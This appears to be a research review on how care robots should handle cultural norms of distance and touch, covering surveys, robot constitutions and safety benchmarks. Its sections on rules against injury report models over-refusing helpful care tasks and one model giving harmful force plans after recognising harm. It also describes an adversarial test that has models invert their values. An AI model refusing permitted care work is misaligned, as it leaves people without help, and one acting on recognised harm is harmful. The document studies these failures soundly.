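Edward Hall, who defined the four zones of personal space, considered culture the main influence on how close people stand. He contrasted contact cultures in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world, where people stand close and touch often, with noncontact cultures in northern Europe, North America and Asia.

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska et al., 2017) compared 8,943 people in 42 countries. Each person saw a drawing of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres with a figure at each end. They imagined being the figure on the left and marked how close the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable, once each for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them.

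Countries differed significantly on all three distances, but Hall's two groups do not describe the pattern well. For each extra degree in a country's average annual temperature, people let strangers come 0.82 centimetres closer but kept 1.27 centimetres more distance from people they were close to. People in a country that averages 25 degrees would therefore keep about 16 centimetres less distance from a stranger, and 25 centimetres more from a partner or close friend, than people in a country that averages 5. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). A developer therefore can't give each country one closeness score, because the right distance also depends on whether people treat the robot as a stranger or as something more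 familiar.

Sex and age mattered less. Women preferred about 4 centimetres more distance from strangers than men did, although the gap was larger in some countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. People 50 years older preferred about 4 centimetres more distance from acquaintances and people close to them.

Sorokowska and colleagues give average distances of 135 centimetres for a stranger, 92 for an acquaintance and 32 for a close person. These averages call for caution because the same three numbers appear in the paper's statistical models as intercepts, the values predicted when age, temperature and all the other factors are zero, with standard errors of 21 to 27 centimetres. People clearly want strangers farther away than friends, but these exact values are not reliable enough to program into a robot.

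The country results also depend on who answered. The Romanian sample had 56 people, 48 of them women, and women tended to want more distance from strangers. The researchers recruited people through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping centres, so the samples are unlikely to be representative of their countries. They collected the answers in 2013, before preferred distances rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic.

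A mark on a paper scale records the distance people think they prefer, but they may behave differently when somebody walks up to them. The drawing on the scale also leaves out the approaching person's sex, speed and gaze, and it can't show how people would react to a machine with its arms raised.

### Which parts of the body people let others touch

In *Topography of social touching depends on emotional bonds between humans*, Suvilehto, Glerean and colleagues (2015) asked 1,368 people in Finland, France, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom where others could touch them. Participants saw front and back outlines of a body, with a word for someone they knew, such as an aunt or a male friend. They coloured in the areas they would allow this person to touch.

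Participants allowed partners to touch them almost anywhere, close friends and relatives to touch the head and upper body, and strangers to touch only the hands. The permitted area grew with the strength of the emotional bond, which participants rated from 1 to 10. The bond accounted for 54% of the variation in that area on average, from 45% in Russia to 73% in Finland.

The area of the body that people allowed others to touch grew with the strength of the bond at about the same rate in all five countries, but the starting point differed. British participants allowed the least touch overall. Finns allowed more than Italians, the reverse of what Hall's grouping predicts. This result surprised the Finnish and Italian members of the research team.

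In a smaller experiment, 76 Finns coloured the areas of the body where they were sensitive to touch, pain and pleasure. The areas where permission to touch depended most on the relationship matched the map of pleasure (correlation 0.45) better than the map of pain (0.21). The pain thresholds behind the industrial force limits are therefore a poor guide to where people mind being touched.

All five countries are European. In *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*, Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with 255 people in Japan and compared them with 386 of the British participants. The Japanese participants allowed others to touch 17% of the body on average and the British 15%, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The sex of the person touching mattered more. Excluding partners, participants allowed women to touch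 18% of the body and men 12%, and the gap was widest among Japanese women.

The overall difference is small, but the differences for particular parts of the body are larger. British participants were more willing to have their faces, hands and arms touched, whereas Japanese participants were more willing to have their legs and feet touched. The British baseline for the face was 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 (none of the face) to 1 (all of it). A robot could therefore need more caution when wiping faces in Japan and when helping people put on socks in Britain.

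These maps have gaps that matter for care. The list of people included relatives, friends, acquaintances and strangers, but no nurses or robots. The British and Japanese participants answered for "everyday situations", which don't include being washed by someone else. The maps also don't distinguish a kiss on the cheek from a wipe, or a light touch from a hard one. If a care robot counts as a stranger, a rule based on the maps would prevent it from wiping anyone's face, but would also prevent a new nurse from doing so. The maps are better evidence of how intimate it is to touch someone's face than of whether a carer may do it.

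### Which kind of variation is largest

Suvilehto and colleagues' comparison of Britain and Japan gives the clearest evidence of how touch norms differ. They used three factors to predict how much of the body each participant let each person touch.

| Factor | Share of the variation it explained |
|---|---|
| How pleasant the participant found that person's touch | 11.3% |
| Strength of the emotional bond | 8.6% |
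| Country | 0.4% |
| Everything else | About 80% |

Relationship clearly matters more than country in this study. Differences between individuals are probably larger still, but the study doesn't isolate them. The unexplained 80% also includes careless colouring and aspects of a relationship that the two ratings miss. The pleasantness rating reflects both the relationship and how much the participant likes being touched.

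Averages hide much of the variation between individuals. When the researchers replaced individual answers with each country's average for each relationship, such as mother or cousin, the same factors explained 85% of the variation instead of 20%. The 54% in the five-country study also comes from averages for each relationship. Averages are useful for testing a theory of social bonds, but a care robot touches one person at a time, so it will encounter all the individual variation that averaging removes.

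Country matters more for some kinds of touch. For example, it accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in how many kinds of affectionate touch people exchange with their partners. No comparable figure separates the effects of country and relationship on the distance people keep, so we can't safely rank the two. Either way, individuals differ widely, even within the group of volunteers that Gao and colleagues tested in a single laboratory.

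### Whether human differences carry over to robots

A developer might program its robots to keep the same distances from people that people in each country keep from one another. In an online survey for *Cultural Differences in How an Engagement-Seeking Robot Should Approach a Group of People*, Joosse, Poppe and colleagues (2014) tested part of this idea by asking 181 people in China, Argentina and the United States to judge how appropriately a robot approached a small group.

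Survey participants generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone, as they would expect of a human. But Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentinians answered much as Americans did. Hall's grouping predicts closer distances in Argentina but not in China, so a manufacturer that used it would have chosen unsuitable distances for both countries. Participants only imagined the robot's approach, and they might answer differently with a robot in the room.

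In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues do not expect human approach norms to transfer one-to-one to robots, because robots have features that people lack. A robot may have no face to read or be half a person's height. Rules about strangers also apply if people see the robot as a guest, but not if they see it as equipment.

Most cross-cultural research concerns people who use a robot. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) instead surveyed 345 people in Germany and Japan about a cleaning robot they might come across. Their position is closer to that of the resident when a nurse sends a robot to her, although cleaning floors does not require touching anyone.

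A robot can also acquire human norms that nobody chose for it. People who steer a robot remotely tend to keep the distances usual in their own culture. If a company trains a VLA on recordings from operators in one city, the model may reproduce that city's habits wherever the company sells the robot.

### Touches written by language models

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about customs, so a developer could also ask it to adapt a robot's touches to a culture. Ren and Belpaeme (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*.

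In one study, researchers asked foundation models to describe touches on the bare forearm that would express one of 12 emotions, such as anger, love, pride or envy. Each prompt specified a Chinese context, a Belgian context or no cultural context, and whether a robot was touching a person or a person was touching a robot. For anger, the models described a swift slap on the back of the hand in the Belgian context and a quick, firm drag down the arm in the Chinese context.

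Ninety people read the descriptions of touches. Eighteen Chinese and 18 Belgian participants read descriptions written for their own culture, and another 18 from each group read those written for the other culture. The remaining 18, whose cultural background was not specified, read descriptions written for no particular culture. Each participant judged 36 touches, choosing the emotion from 12 options plus "none of these" and marking each touch as appropriate, inappropriate or maybe.

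| Readers | Culture in the prompt | Emotions recognised above chance | Robot touches person: inappropriate | Person touches robot: inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 6 of 12 | 29% | 12% |
| Chinese | Belgian | 2 of 12 | 35% | 30% |
| Belgian | Belgian | 6 of 12 | 29% | 12% |
| Belgian | Chinese | 1 of 12 | 40% | 19% |
| Not specified | None | 6 of 12 | 27% | 10% |

Readers whose culture matched the prompt recognised anger, fear, surprise, love, gratitude and sympathy more often than chance, which was about 8%. For anger, half of the Chinese readers' answers and 59% of the Belgian readers' were correct. Nobody reliably recognised pride, envy or embarrassment. When the cultures didn't match, recognition fell sharply and more touches seemed inappropriate.

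Who touched whom mattered more than culture in most of these comparisons. Across all the groups, readers called 32% of the robot's touches inappropriate, but only 17% of the touches a person gave a robot. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the paper's counts and abstract support the result given here. Many readers found the touches too intimate or unnatural. They often objected to touches they interpreted as anger, and sometimes to those they interpreted as love, such as fingertips running softly from the elbow to the hand.

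The most worrying result for a care home is that readers rejected 29% of the robot's touches even when the prompt named the right culture. The rule was also lenient, counting a touch as appropriate if it would suit any situation. Matching the culture lowered the rejection rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Prompts that named no culture did about as well as the matched ones, but different people judged them, so the comparison is rough.

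The experiment has serious limitations. The participants only read about touches, and they read in English, which wasn't the first language of the Chinese or Belgian participants. Each percentage for inappropriate touches comes from only nine people, and the significance tests treat each answer as independent, so a few strict participants could have changed a result. Ren and Belpaeme deliberately left moral and social limits out of the prompts to see what the models would produce, whereas a company selling a care robot would add such limits. The study included touches to the forearm meant to express envy, which no care robot needs to do, but it didn't include practical touches such as wiping.

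The three models are also several generations old. Current models may describe customs more accurately, but a robot also has to recognise from its cameras which custom applies. *NormViz* (2026) points out that most tests of cultural knowledge use only text, although a norm depends on who does what to whom and in which setting. Photographs that show such norms are hard to find and label, so *NormViz* generates images from written knowledge about cultures. These images can inherit errors and stereotypes from the text they are based on. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies culture-specific tests to social robots run by language models. Even if a robot answers questions about customs correctly, that does not show that it touches people gently.

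### Choosing a starting point

A developer could give every robot the same cautious default, load a setting for each country, or have the robot learn a setting for each person. For example, a robot in a Leeds care home might have to decide whether to wipe soup off the chin of an 84-year-old woman who grew up in Osaka and moved to Leeds at 30.

A robot with a country setting has to treat her as either British or Japanese, but she fits neither group in the data. The study of Britain and Japan excluded Japanese participants who had spent more than a year abroad, and anyone in the British sample whose first language wasn't English or who didn't identify as British or Irish. These exclusions made sense for comparing two cultures, but they removed about a quarter of the original British sample. They would also have removed many care-home residents and staff.

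Even for someone who fits her country's profile perfectly, the setting may help very little. Let σ be the standard deviation of comfortable distances across everyone the robot might meet, and let s be the share of the variance that country explains. A robot that knows the country is still typically wrong by

σ × √(1 − s)

The results from Gao and colleagues suggest that people's preferred distances from a small humanoid have a standard deviation of roughly 28 centimetres, if they follow a bell curve. If country explained a quarter of the variance, knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error in predicting their preference from 28 centimetres to 24. If it explained 0.4%, as it did for touch in Britain and Japan, the error would fall by less than a millimetre. The true share for distance from robots is unknown, but country would have to explain far more than a quarter of the variance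 before a robot could use a country setting instead of asking the resident.

Country settings can also be criticised for stereotyping. Suppose a robot guesses from a resident's name or face that she dislikes being touched, so it stands farther from her than from the woman in the next chair. If the resident has lived in Leeds for 54 years, she may reasonably feel insulted. Making the robot more cautious doesn't solve the problem. If it asks her three times before helping but asks her neighbour only once, she gets slower care because of where she was born. Removing the country setting is not enough to prevent this, because a foundation model may make the same guess from her accent without being told to.

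Good nurses learn about customs because ignorance of them can hurt people, but knowing a custom doesn't justify applying it to someone without asking. Some residents do not want a man to wash them, and in parts of Southeast Asia touching an adult's head can be disrespectful. A nurse who knows this can ask questions she would not otherwise have thought of. A care home could ask every resident such questions on arrival, including who may touch her head, whether she cares about the sex of a carer or the sound of a robot's voice, and whether she would rather hold the washcloth herself. The resident from Osaka would then benefit from cultural knowledge without being treated differently from her neighbour.

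Country settings suit conventions that everyone in a place has to share. The delivery robot in the corridor experiment kept left because people in Japan do, and it would be foolish to learn a separate passing side for each resident. Such a setting depends on the robot's location rather than a person's origin, so it singles nobody out. The robot would pass the resident from Osaka on the side usual in her care home. A country setting is less suited to deciding whether the robot may touch her face, because her neighbours don't need to share her answer.

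The cautious default avoids guessing about people's origins and lets a manufacturer test one set of rules instead of 42. But "cautious" is hard to define for all cultures at once. A robot that obeyed the strictest norm found anywhere would never touch a face, so a resident with soup on her chin would have to wait until a nurse was free to wipe it off. Moderate caution is also hard to define, because a distance that seems polite in Boston may seem cold elsewhere.

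A default procedure is easier to defend than a default list of permitted touches. If the robot pauses at a distance, shows the cloth, asks, and stops at any sign of refusal, it leaves most of the decision to the resident. This procedure isn't culturally neutral, because some people find repeated requests tiresome or expect the robot to speak to their eldest son first, and others consider it rude to refuse a carer. But asking unnecessarily bothers the resident much less than touching her face when she doesn't want it.

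Learning settings for each person works best for the migrant resident. After a few days, the robot might know that she likes a warm cloth, prefers to wipe her own mouth and wants the robot to approach from her left. Her birthplace matters only to the extent that it shaped the preferences she has expressed. The objection that the robot is stereotyping her is then much weaker, provided that it doesn't start with a guess based on her appearance.

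A robot that learns a resident's preferences from her reactions still needs a default for the first day, when an unwelcome touch may frighten her most. It also has to interpret those reactions, and culture affects how people refuse. If she says "Don't trouble yourself" because a direct no seems impolite, a robot that takes this as modesty will learn the wrong preference and repeat the mistake every day. Knowledge of customs could help by adding to the phrases and gestures that the robot treats as a possible no. The robot should use this longer list with every resident to avoid singling anyone out.

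Her preferences may also change. People with dementia sometimes return to their first language, and a resident who does so may also become less comfortable with habits she acquired later in life. A setting the robot learned when she was 84 could then be wrong at 88, even with years of data to support it. Staff need to be able to see and delete what the robot has learned. They also need to keep the record private, because it describes how a vulnerable person reacts when somebody touches her.

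With this resident, the robot could sensibly follow the care home's conventions when moving around, use the cautious procedure for the first wipe, and go by her own answers after that. Her answers can let it work faster or come closer, but it should still need permission. This works less well for a resident who can't express a preference and has no family to describe one. The robot may have to use the default with him indefinitely, and staff who see him every day will have to judge whether it suits him.

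## Norms written as instructions

The easiest way for a developer to get a robot to show the cloth, ask first and stop at any sign of refusal is to write the procedure in ordinary language and add it to the instructions of the model that controls the robot. This creates a written norm, which the model must interpret in each scene. To follow "Don't wipe anyone who seems upset", the model has to decide what counts as upset and whether the woman in front of the robot is upset. By contrast, a controller that enforces a limit of 9 newtons only compares a sensor reading with a number, so the same reading always gives the same answer.

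*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety test for language models that direct humanoids, uses rules with exact thresholds to avoid the ambiguity of plain English. For example, one rule limits speed to 30% when a person is less than 1 metre away. The rules appear only once, at the start of the model's instructions. The threshold defines "close", but the model still has to check the distance and apply the rule, perhaps many steps later.

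Numerical rules work well for what *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) calls action safety, which means keeping a robot's movements within physical limits. They work poorly for decision safety, which concerns whether an action suits the situation, because no sensor measures whether soup on someone's chin is a good enough reason to wake them. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes that the control layer, rather than the language model, still keeps physical contact safe.

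### The first robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers tell or train a model to follow when it controls a robot. The idea comes from constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) applied a constitution to 53 one-armed robots that collected training data in four buildings over seven months. One model described what a robot saw, a second proposed tasks, and a further step filtered out unsuitable ones. The prompts for both proposing and filtering tasks included the constitution.

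Its first three rules adapt the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. Asimov's robots may not injure a human or allow harm through inaction, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Ahn and colleagues dropped the clause about inaction because their robots could do little to prevent harm. They also put self-protection above obedience because people were more likely to endanger the robots than the robots were to endanger people. Other rules barred sharp objects, electrical devices, anything heavier than a book, and all tasks involving "humans, animals or living things".

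A robot following this constitution could not wipe a resident's face. One sample answer in the filtering prompt even rejects the task "Pick person" because the robot "cannot harm a person". Treating contact as harm is reasonable for a robot tidying an office, but useless as a contact norm for robots that provide care.

Ahn and colleagues tested the rules in five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, including people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. When neither the proposal prompt nor the filter prompt included rules, 15% of the tasks that passed the filter were safe and feasible. The share was 57% with rules in the filter prompt alone, 67% with rules in the proposal prompt alone, and 83% with rules in both.

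The filter did less well in ordinary scenes, where it caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks. Human operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues warn that a model isn't guaranteed to follow its prompt, so their robots also paused whenever the force on a joint exceeded a threshold, and a person kept the robots in sight unless their workspace was fenced off.

### Generating rules from images and injury reports

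A short list written by hand leaves out most of what can go wrong in a home. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules instead, in six steps:

1. The researchers take a frame from a video of everyday tasks in a home or office.
2. A VLM suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
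3. The VLM invents several situations that fit the new image, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
4. At the same time, it writes rules against the undesirable instructions. An image with an added chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. A model goes through the collected rules and keeps each one only if it adds something new and doesn't create an ethical conflict.
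6. To amend a rule, a model imagines a case in which the rule gives the wrong result, then adds wording to cover it. It can repeat this several times.

Asimov's first law shows why the last step is useful. A robot forbidden to injure humans could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

Injury reports go through a similar process. Sermanet and colleagues used 338,265 cases from American emergency departments in 2023 and had a model turn reports into scenes with actions that would raise or lower the risk of injury. The method can also derive rules from these scenes, but the team drew all the rules in the robot constitutions it scored from images and used the injury scenes to test those constitutions.

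Some of the generated rules are closer to what a care robot needs. One constitution requires the robot to "communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions", which, taken literally, would include picking up a spoon. Another generated rule forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which would keep the robot out of most residents' rooms. In a live test, a model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

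Sermanet and colleagues argue that people should review and edit a robot's constitution for each workplace, rather than use one constitution for all robots. People can do this because the rules are in plain language. A factory may want its robots to freeze when people are nearby, whereas a hospital may need them to keep working.

### What the 84.3% alignment rate measures

Sermanet and colleagues scored the constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of scenes paired with instructions. Given a constitution, a model classifies each instruction as violating it or not. The alignment rate is the share of these classifications that match people's judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. Random guessing scores about 50%.

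The best constitution's 84.3% is the average of its scores on two tests. In the normal test, the model uses its ordinary judgement. In the adversarial test, which is meant to imitate a compromised model, the researchers tell the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow the constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
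| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| A shorter generated constitution | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| The best generated constitution | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal test, the best constitution scored about four percentage points more than no constitution. The comparison is rough, because without a constitution the researchers instead asked the model whether the instruction was undesirable. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the same test. A capable model therefore supplies most of the judgement itself, and detailed rules help mainly when its own values are unreliable.

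The best constitution is as long as a short novel, which is too long for most care-home staff to check. Some of its lead may be luck, because it came first among 339 constitutions. More amendments didn't always help. Ten rounds of amendments made Asimov's laws worse on both tests.

The alignment rate weights all errors equally, so refusing to cut a banana lowers it as much as allowing a robot to cut a hand. It also measures judgements about instructions rather than movements, so it can't show how hard the VLA presses.

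### Whether models obey stated physical limits

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which includes a test of rules about a robot's own body. For example, a model gets a picture of several objects and a rule that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, and has to point to the objects the robot may lift. The answer counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object.

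The test has 164 pairs of rules and images. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% for the models available in September 2025. Rules about the gripper's shape and type were among the hardest, accounting for 26% of the violations by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 20% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. The models could read the rules well enough, but had to judge an object's weight, material or shape from a picture.

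Reasoning for longer generally reduced violations, as *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also reports. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 examples in which it listed every object and marked whether each one satisfied the rule before answering. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models compared, and its reasoning became half as long. A robot about to wipe a face could use a similar checklist, noting whether each person nearby is awake, has agreed and has healthy skin.

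Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the model follows physical safety rules substantially better than version 1.5. The model, released in April, beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash when it answered by pointing but did worse when it drew boxes around objects. In July, Google reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed version 1.6 and other leading models on this test. According to *ARC* (2026), the same release introduced another safety evaluation, ASIMOV-Agentic.

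These scores are only indirect evidence about touch, because none of ASIMOV-2.0's categories deals with contact with a person's body. Its rules cover things like payload, temperature, grippers and permitted objects. Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. That probably excludes wiping a frail resident's face, however well a developer writes the instructions.

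### When a rule against injury blocks useful contact

Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, tested how a general rule against injury affects tasks that require force on a human body. Three tasks were helpful (setting a dislocated wrist, making the first cut in stomach surgery and massaging a neck) and three were harmful (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone).

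Xie and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini an image and a task. The models had to respond with a duration and a wrench, which in robotics means a set of forces and torques. The researchers used five versions of the prompt, each with and without a safety rule, and collected 1,800 responses. They counted a response as a force plan if the wrench had a magnitude above 5, on a scale without units.

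The safety rule consisted of Asimov's first law, including the clause about inaction, and an instruction to provide no plan if the model might be violating that law.

A second experiment asked the same models how hard a gripper should squeeze. Any force above zero counted as a plan. The experiment left out the surgery and stabbing tasks, made the two remaining harmful requests less extreme, and added two gentle tasks, checking a swollen wrist and a swollen neck for fractures. It produced 360 responses.

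| Type of plan | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful force | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful force | 50% | 38% |
| Harmful grasp | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grasp | 91% | 45% |

The rule prevented most harmful plans, but it also removed about a quarter of the helpful plans involving force and half of those involving grasping. Some of those refusals were sensible, since few people would want a general-purpose robot to begin stomach surgery. Plans for that task fell from 49% to 30%, and plans for setting a wrist fell from 67% to 53%, while plans for massaging a neck stayed at 33%. The refusals in the grasping test are more worrying for caregiving, because half of the helpful tasks in that test needed little force.

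Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. At the rates in the first experiment, the rule would prevent about 0.34 harmful plans per 1,000 requests and block about 120 helpful ones. It is then worthwhile if preventing one harmful plan matters more than avoiding about 350 refusals of help. At the rates in the grasping test, the threshold is about 700 refusals. Preventing a strangling justifies 700 delayed massages, but a care home may want to remove the rule if the robot keeps refusing ordinary requests.

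The trade-off varied too much between models to be a fixed effect of written rules. In the grasping test, GPT-4.1 Mini kept all its helpful grasps with the rule, while its harmful ones fell from 100% to about 5% at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made no harmful grasps even without the rule, so the rule only reduced the share of helpful requests it answered with a grasp, from 73% to zero.

Models also sometimes broke the rule after recognising harm. In the first experiment, the models detected harm in 71% of the harmful requests, but Gemini 2.0 Flash often provided a force anyway.

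No robot carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show that any of the helpful ones would have worked. A wrench above the threshold could still point in the wrong direction or injure the patient. The three models are also old. Xie and colleagues briefly tried OpenAI's o3 and o4 models, which refused every request. *LEASH* (2026) reports over-caution near people in much newer models on a physical robot.

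Xie and colleagues point out that night-time care for older people often includes massage and repositioning a wrist or neck. They want researchers to test models on these tasks as well as on harmful ones. With the rule in place, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced no harmful plans for grasping but also no longer helped anyone, so a developer who measured only harmful plans would have given it a perfect score.

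### A face-wiping rule tested on five cases

A developer might begin with these instructions for the care robot:

1. Keep residents' faces clean after meals.
2. Do what staff and relatives ask.
3. Wipe gently, and stop if the resident is uncomfortable.
4. Never injure anyone.

Each instruction sounds reasonable, but together they fail in common situations.

Suppose a resident has fallen asleep with soup on her chin. One model might see no sign of discomfort, so it wipes her face with a wet cloth and wakes her. Another might leave her alone, reasoning that waking her would make her uncomfortable. The word "uncomfortable" is vague enough to allow both readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares rules for AI with laws and notes that even people find it hard to interpret such rules consistently. Two different robots in the same care home could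 therefore follow different policies when given the same instruction.

A vague instruction also causes trouble when a resident agrees to the wipe but flinches as the cloth touches her. The model may treat the flinch as discomfort, or it may wait for her to complain. The instruction doesn't define stopping, so the robot may freeze with the cloth still touching her.

The rules can conflict when a relative gives an order. For example, a resident might turn her head away when the robot tries to wipe her face, and her son might say, "Just wipe it, she always makes a fuss." The robot should continue under the second instruction but stop under the third. Ranking the rules as Asimov did doesn't solve this, because preventing injury comes first and obedience comes next. A soft cloth won't injure her, so the robot could end up obeying her son even though she turned away.

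The first and fourth instructions conflict when the resident has an open wound. If soup has dried around a graze on her chin, cleaning it could hurt her, but leaving it could irritate the skin. A cautious model might refuse to wipe her face at all, even though her cheeks are healthy.

An elderly visitor with icing on her lip is sitting beside her sister, a resident, and the robot mistakes the visitor for a resident too. This is an error of perception. A better definition of "resident" wouldn't help, because the model interprets the word correctly but misidentifies the person.

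In the wound case, the robot may also mistake blood for tomato soup and rub the graze. A model that answers correctly about a wound described in words could still miss one on camera. In ASIMOV-2.0, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower for videos than for text, and GPT-5's was 40 points lower.

### Revising the rule

The developer can remove much of the vagueness by naming signs the robot can observe, and settle the conflicts by stating which instruction takes priority:

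1. Wipe only people on the staff's face-wiping list. If you aren't sure who someone is, ask staff.
2. Show the cloth and ask before every wipe. Start only after a spoken yes, a nod or a chin lifted towards the cloth. Never start if the person's eyes are closed.
3. Wipe only the chin and cheeks. If you see broken skin or possible blood, don't touch the face. Call a nurse.
4. If the person turns away, pulls back, pushes your arm or says anything like no, lift the cloth off and move your hand at least 30 centimetres away.
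5. Nobody else's request overrides these instructions. If two of them conflict, choose the option with less contact and tell staff.

The new instructions omit the word "gently" because the developer can set a force limit in the controller instead. They handle all five cases if the model sees the scene correctly, but each case can still go wrong.

| Case | What the robot should now do | What can still go wrong |
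|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Wait until she wakes | She is awake with her eyes closed, and nobody cleans her chin |
| Flinching | Lift the cloth and move back | The cloth and the robot's hand hide the flinch from the camera |
| Open wound | Call a nurse | The model takes blood for soup |
| Visitor | Leave her alone, since she isn't on the list | The model mistakes her for her sister, who is on it |
| Relative's order | Decline unless the resident agrees | She nods at her son, and the model takes this as a yes |

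Most of the remaining failures are misperceptions, which more careful wording can't fix. The flinch is also a timing problem. Jindal and colleagues asked models to find the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of people's answers in 56% of the videos. A cloth moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 5 centimetres in half a second, which could take it from the corner of the mouth almost to the eye.

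The revision also creates new gaps, so it needs exceptions for emergencies, when the option with less contact could kill someone, and for residents with dementia who can't give a clear yes. Each exception adds text that can conflict with the other instructions.

Stricter wording can make the robot safer only by making it less useful. Suppose that in 1,000 wipes, 20 of the faces have broken skin. If the model detects 90% of these and mistakes soup for blood on 10% of the healthy faces, the robot will wipe two wounds and call a nurse unnecessarily 98 times. The developer might then instruct it to call a nurse about any red mark. If this raised detection to 95% and false alarms to 30%, the robot would wipe one wound and make 294 unnecessary calls. Nurses who answer that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. A model that recognized wounds more accurately could reduce both missed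 wounds and false alarms.

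## Norms learned from people

The revised instructions for the face wipe still don't specify how fast the cloth should move, how long the robot should pause or how firmly a particular resident likes to be wiped. Most people would struggle to put these things into numbers, but a carer can demonstrate them and a resident can react to them, so a developer can have a model learn them. A learned norm is a regularity that a model infers from people's behaviour or judgements.

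People's behavior, their stated preferences and the norms they would endorse on reflection can differ. Suppose the carers in one home usually wipe faces without asking, because lunch runs late and they have many residents to see. On a questionnaire, most residents tick "I don't mind." After a week in which carers ask first and readily accept a no, the same residents might decide that everyone should ask. A robot trained on videos of the carers would learn not to ask, and one trained on the questionnaire would learn that asking is optional. Only the residents' considered opinion supports the rule the developer wrote, and it takes the longest to collect.

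### Imitating carers

Imitation learning, the method already described for training VLAs, teaches a model to reproduce movements from recordings of people. For the face wipe, the recordings could show carers wiping faces themselves or steering a robot that does. Each movement the robot makes changes what its sensors pick up next, so small errors can build up. If the arm drifts to a position that isn't in the recordings, the model has no example of how to get back. Simple versions of the method also average people's habits. If half the carers pause 10 centimetres from the face and half at 30, a model trained to minimise its squared error will pause at 20, which none of them did. Diffusion policies, which build a movement by gradually refining random noise, can keep the two habits separate. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), a robot with such a policy dressed people while they moved their arms,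 and they rated it more comfortable than the alternatives.

Gentle touch is hard to record. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians wash six able-bodied volunteers, aged 22 to 31, with wet wipes. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure pads each, and cameras tracked both people's movements. Only one of the 128 recordings covers the face, where the pressure was mild. Readings from mild pressure were largely indistinguishable from noise, and some fell below the gloves' detection limit of 0.04 newtons. The gloves also couldn't distinguish a push into the skin from a drag along it. A robot could learn the path of a gentle wipe from such data, but little about its force.

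The researchers then had a robot arm with a soft hand repeat a back wash on a mannequin, 20 times more slowly than the clinician. When the robot replayed the movement without correcting for pressure, it pressed much harder than the clinician had. Its pressure was closer to the clinician's when it wore a pressure-sensing glove and corrected itself, but friction sometimes curled its fingers. Because curled fingers couldn't produce the target pressure, the controller kept driving the arm further into the mannequin until the researchers added a time limit. Lakshmipathy and colleagues consider the system unready for people, mainly because it assumes a motionless body and their volunteers moved a lot.

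Even a perfect copy would only press the way clinicians press, whether or not the person being washed likes it.

### Inferring priorities from behaviour

In cost inference, which roboticists usually call inverse reinforcement learning, a developer tries to recover the priorities behind people's behaviour instead of copying their movements:

1. The developer lists features that might matter, such as the length of a path and how close it comes to a resident.
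2. Observers record what people chose and what else they could have done.
3. Software finds weights that make the chosen options cheaper than the rejected ones, allowing for occasional mistakes.
4. The robot uses those weights to choose the cheapest option in new situations.

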